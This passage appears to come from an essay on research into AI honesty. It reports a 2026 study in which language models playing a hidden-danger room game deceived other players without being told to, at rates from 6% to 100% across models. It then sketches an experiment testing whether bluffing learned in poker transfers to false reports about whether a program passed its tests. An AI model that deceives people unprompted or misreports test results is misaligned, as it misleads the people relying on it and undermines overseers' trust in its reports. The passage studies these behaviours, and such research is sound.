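Behaviour in one game is also a poor guide to behaviour in general. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent language models in a game where one player knows which of four rooms is dangerous. The informed player acted deceptively in 73% of games without being told to, but the rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for three other models. These figures count keeping quiet about the danger as deception. When the researchers told all the players that one of them knew which room was dangerous, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models.

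Bottman and Oblomkov measured honesty on new problems of the kind each model had trained on, so their results do not show transfer to other tasks either. To test for transfer, a researcher could train copies of one language model to play poker, some against opponents who can fold and others against opponents who always call. Both groups would learn the game, but only the first could win hands by bluffing. The researcher would then give all the copies an unrelated task, such as reporting whether a program had passed its tests, and compare how often the two groups made false statements.
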